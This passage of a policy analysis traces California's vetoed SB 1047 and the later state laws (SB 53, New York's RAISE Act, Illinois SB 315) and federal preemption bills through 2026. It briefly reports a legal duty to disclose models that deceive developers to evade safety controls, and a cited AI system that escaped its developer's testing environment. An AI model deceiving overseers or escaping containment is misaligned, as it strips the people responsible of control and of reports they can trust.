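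A company could still decline to sell the model in California, just as a pork producer could. Lofgren's letter gives the example of Meta, which had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Giving up California would be expensive, but the pork producers faced an expensive choice too, and they lost their case. SB 1047 also did not prescribe how to train a model. A developer could have used the same safety protocol and training run for the whole country.

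### Two companies in Texas

Suppose a company in Texas spends $150 million on the computing power to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations, and sells access to it in California. SB 1047 would have applied to this company, and a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost it up to $15 million in civil penalties.

The company could still have objected that California's pork law governs sales in California, while SB 1047's first duties applied to training and the bill did not mention sales. If the company had trained the model before deciding to enter the California market, it could have broken the law before it had anything to do with the state. A court might have read the bill narrowly to avoid that result.

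Suppose a second Texas company trains an equally expensive model, puts it online for anyone to download and does no business in California. Wiener assured Lofgren that the bill's duties came from "doing business in California", which would leave this company out. But the bill defined a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, wherever that person might be, and the definition did not require doing business in California. Read literally, the bill covered the second company too.

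California would have struggled to enforce SB 1047 against a company that trained a model in Texas and gave it away from there. California courts can hear a case only if the defendant has some connection to the state, and training and releasing a model in Texas is close to the wholly out-of-state conduct that a state cannot control. The bill allowed a judge to reject one application of the law and keep the rest. In practice, it would have applied to a company that sold its model but probably not to one that gave its model away.

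Californians could download the second company's model anyway. Lofgren and Eshoo raised this objection and concluded that the bill would do little to stop people from building weapons. They were right about such a company, but few companies with $100 million to spend on a model would want to give up all business in California.

A federal law could reach both Texas companies. But it would be similarly hard to apply to a foreign developer that did no business in the United States, which is why Lofgren and Eshoo also wanted the federal government to negotiate with other countries.

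### Did California know enough?

OpenAI argued that federal agencies should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they have the technical knowledge and the means to manage a crisis. It also warned that states would compete with the federal government for a small pool of experts. This is plausible because frontier AI safety is a small field, but OpenAI did not estimate how many experts California would need.

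Anthropic answered that California could use federal expertise, since the AI Safety Institute was likely to publish guidance on national security risks. SB 1047 already did this to some extent. It required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and the state's own guidance and audit rules had to be consistent with it. A nine-member board, with seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure, would have approved the state's guidance and audit rules.

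This arrangement depended on a federal institute that California did not control and that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A state that relies on federal expertise is vulnerable if the federal government loses interest, which is an odd weakness in a law meant to make up for federal inaction.

The state's own staff could spot technical problems but had poor information. In a June 2024 analysis, Assembly privacy committee staff questioned SB 1047's rule for fine-tuned models, which would have kept the original developer responsible until someone else's fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing power as the original threshold. They doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. The staff used leaked figures from a Twitter post, which they admitted might not be reliable. These suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4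 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI said that fine-tuning could start to change a model's behavior after roughly 200,000. SB 1047 would have given the state better information, because the Attorney General could have demanded unredacted protocols and audit reports.

Lofgren's main technical objection was that the bill relied on NIST guidance that did not yet exist and on tests that were not ready. She and seven other California Democrats in the House repeated on 15 August that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Wiener replied that NIST had just published a detailed draft and that waiting for complete clarity would mean never legislating.

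Immature science is a reason for any legislature to be careful, including Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo suggested federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. These controls would not require measuring what a model can do, but they would not help against a cyberattack.

### Is it fair to set rules for everyone?

Frazier and Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute think tank, complain that a few large Democratic states want to "impose their will on the rest of the country". They say that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York produced almost a quarter of more than 1,000 AI bills. Most bills never pass, and the total includes bills on subjects such as chatbots and hiring software, so it is a poor measure of how much states regulate frontier models.

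Frazier's argument about consent is better. If California's rules delay a model or change how a company trains it, they will affect people in other states who did not elect the lawmakers who wrote them. He notes that Virginia had about a fifth of the country's population at the founding but no more authority over national affairs than Delaware. He would let states regulate how people use AI within their borders and leave regulation of frontier model development to Congress.

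But people in other states do not consent to the risks either. If a developer in San Francisco tests a model badly and someone uses it to start an epidemic, the disease will spread to other states. Without a law, a handful of companies decide for the whole country how much testing models get. Frazier's argument is strongest if a state law delays useful models and does little for safety. Anthropic, which would have had to comply with SB 1047, thought the bill's burdens were probably manageable.

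The patchwork objection is about many states acting at once. OpenAI warned of "a patchwork of state laws", and the business coalition behind the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) asked for a national approach. Neither could point to a conflicting state law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so they were making a forecast, much as the bill's supporters were.

A year later, the forecast had not come true. Fu and Phillips-Robins reported that 41 states had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow, and that conflict over model development was still "plausible, but unrealized". Different rules can also be compatible. If two states require a safety protocol, a company can usually write one that meets the stricter state's requirements. It would need two models only if one state demanded something that another prohibited. Fifty slightly different sets of forms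 and deadlines would still be a nuisance, and Fu and Phillips-Robins thought that overlapping rules could eventually become less efficient than a single federal standard.

Supporters could also answer both complaints by noting that Congress, where every state has a vote, can override California. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that if Congress ever passed meaningful regulation, "it can preempt CA legislation". They were right about the law, but preemption would not restore the money a company had already spent on audits or the months lost if it had held back a useful model.

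Supporters also cannot easily argue that Congress is too gridlocked to regulate AI while relying on it to correct a bad state law. The more confident they are about the gridlock, the less they can reassure anyone who thinks California will get it wrong.

Past cases suggest that state laws can prompt Congress to act. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, over the auto industry's opposition. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, the industry asked for national standards. Congress overrode the states' rules in 1967 but allowed California to seek waivers, so the state kept much of its influence.

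Vermont did less well with its 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. Congress can evidently act quickly when an industry wants a state law overridden, and the federal rule may be weaker than the one the state's advocates fought for.

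## What states and Congress did after the veto

By December 2026, three states had enacted laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI models, and Congress had enacted none. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so their effects can test only some of the predictions made about that bill.

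### California's second bill

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy and appointed three people to lead it, including Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics. The June 2025 report recommended more disclosure by companies, a system for reporting dangerous incidents and better protection for whistleblowers. Wiener expanded SB 53 along these lines the following month.

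SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold but replaces the cost test with one based on company size, so most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law lists topics the framework must cover but sets no other standard for its contents. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

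California now prohibits AI developers from violating their published safety frameworks, which partly addresses Saunders and Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI had broken its own safety procedures. Developers can still legally write weak frameworks.

The reporting rules are narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around safety controls, even if no one has been hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

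Late amendments weakened the bill further. Lawmakers removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 1047's maximum would have started at about $10 million.

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was not a sponsor. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill in a release from Encode (2025). In the same release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action again cited "inaction from the federal government" as a reason for California to act. Anthropic also supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments.

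Encode also recruited child-safety groups. In a letter to Newsom, Encode and 22 other organizations argued that rules like these could have protected children if they had existed when social media began. That comparison fits the whistleblower protections but little else. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Social media's harms to teenagers would not have met that definition.

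### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that dramatically different state approaches could create the patchwork that opponents feared. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026, and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier* that it brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".

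Illinois restored an audit requirement with SB 315, under which large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with their own policies. The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted federal rules, endorsed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The company now describes matching state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

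The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected that nobody, in Illinois or elsewhere, had the infrastructure to carry out the audits credibly. A legal requirement may create a market for auditors, but the first audits could be poor.

The most detailed comparison of these laws is *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The table combines the paper's findings with the California committee's analysis.

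| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
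| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Accounts differ |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees working on safety risks | None | Yes |

CSIS gives Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, but Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* gives it as 72 hours. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

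SB 1047 would have made companies keep dangerous models off the market, while the laws that passed mostly make them explain how they decide whether to release one. CSIS attributes the change largely to industry opposition. It also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect," in which other states moved toward California's version once the state had settled on one that companies could accept.

### The moratorium

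While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI but no federal safety rules.

Encode says it was "instrumental" in organizing the opposition. It led five open letters in about six weeks, together representing more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. It also publicized a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, at least one from every state, opposed the moratorium. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led that letter.

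Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, then shortened it to five years to try to save it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored that compromise before turning against it. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Center for American Progress (2025). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

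Encode's letters show that it worked hard, but not how many senators it persuaded. The result is also weak evidence of how much support frontier AI laws had, because the moratorium was so broad that it united opponents who cared about quite different laws. Blackburn's objections were about children and creators, and Encode's own statement on the lawmakers' letter concentrated on deepfake pornography and fraud.

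DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* recounts that House Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill that autumn, then backed down. California's attorney general cited the state's new frontier law in a letter opposing the moratorium.

### The executive order

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

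The main legal fight has been over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law mostly about discrimination by AI systems. xAI and the Justice Department both sued, but Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a June Associated Press story, carried as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), which said the White House had given no indication that it had gone to court to enforce the order. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether the task force would win a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

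The order may have worked better as a threat. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) credits it with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop New York or Illinois.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

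### Federal bills and the safety groups

The politics changed in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The White House briefly considered government reviews of models before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme in June.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI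 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". Illinois could keep its audits under a federal floor even if Congress required none, but not under a ceiling, which would also prevent states from responding to a new danger until Congress did. The draft's ceiling would have expired after three years unless Congress extended it.

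Encode joined the campaign against this provision. It was part of a coalition that collected thousands of petitions from voters in Trahan's home state, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

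Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its narrower preemption clause covered new obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the state frontier laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targeted.

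In return, the bill would require yearly audits of large developers. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier with continuing access to their records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said it was "very much a step in the right direction" but that important issues remained. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so they probably reflect the most favorable reactions to the bill.

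Carson's group was less satisfied. It objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. The new preemption clause also had no expiry date, and the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. State whistleblower protections might remain in force, since they are not among the three areas the clause lists.

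Encode's position seems to depend on what Congress offers. It fought a moratorium that came with no safety rules and a draft with broad preemption, but it was willing to negotiate over a stronger bill with narrower preemption. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is not among the groups in Trahan's release, and its position is unclear.

Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes its terms, which Reuters reported in September. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text.

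Neither chamber of Congress moved quickly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee.

Democrats won the House in November 2026 and take control of it in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters will probably have to introduce it again. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. This is close to what the safety groups had asked for, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. A state might require faster incident reports from fewer companies, and the two sides could disagree about whether its law was stronger or weaker than the federal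 one. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has called for a single federal standard.

### How the predictions turned out

Supporters of SB 1047 said that Congress would not act in time. More than two years after the veto, Congress has still not passed a binding law on frontier AI safety, so they were right about the inaction. It is harder to judge whether Congress has already been too slow. In 2024 Anthropic thought serious misuse could be one to three years away, and Mythos appeared within two years. Its abilities make that estimate look reasonable, though a model can be capable of serious damage without causing a catastrophe.

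Mythos also shows how little the milder state laws can do. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled it to, whereas SB 1047 included a release ban. An opponent could fairly reply that Anthropic acted responsibly without SB 1047, but a supporter would ask whether a less careful company would have done the same.

The claim that federal agencies could do little without Congress was partly wrong. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five leading companies before release. In June 2026 the government also used export controls to block non-U.S. citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But the testing agreements are voluntary, and export controls do not make a model safe for Americans to use.

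Opponents predicted that companies would leave California or withhold their models. Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which suggests that neither company believed laws of this kind would drive it away. Their support is weaker evidence about SB 1047, whose release ban, shutdown duty and larger penalties never took effect. The fear that developers would stop releasing open models is also untested, because none of the enacted laws has a shutdown duty. Anthropic did withhold a major model, but it did so because of the model's hacking ability rather than a state law.

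The patchwork has not appeared in frontier AI safety. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. A company that reports every incident within the shortest deadline and hires an auditor could satisfy all three. Dunne thinks many developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere, much as global companies did with Europe's data protection law.

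Opponents still have some evidence on their side. New York's original bill was very different from California's law, and a governor had to intervene to align them. Michigan is considering a bill that could cover much cheaper models, including one with $5 million in computing costs if its developer has spent $100 million in total over a year. In *AI Policy Contagion*, the R Street Institute argues that there are several patchworks, on subjects such as pricing algorithms, and that states are now combining child-safety rules with frontier ones. States enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, by Dunne's count. Most of them have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but a company that sells many AI products may still have to comply with a lot of them.

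The state laws may also match because they are mild. Other states could copy SB 53 with little opposition once large developers had accepted it. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, some states might have copied it while others wrote weaker laws to attract companies.

State law has influenced the federal bills. The FRONTIER Act uses SB 53's computing threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Federal policy also influenced state law, since the 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Mythos probably did more than any state law to interest Congress, and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week.

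The federal proposals also revive some of what the states gave up. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the Senate draft's power to block a release would give the federal government more direct control over dangerous models than SB 1047 would have given California.
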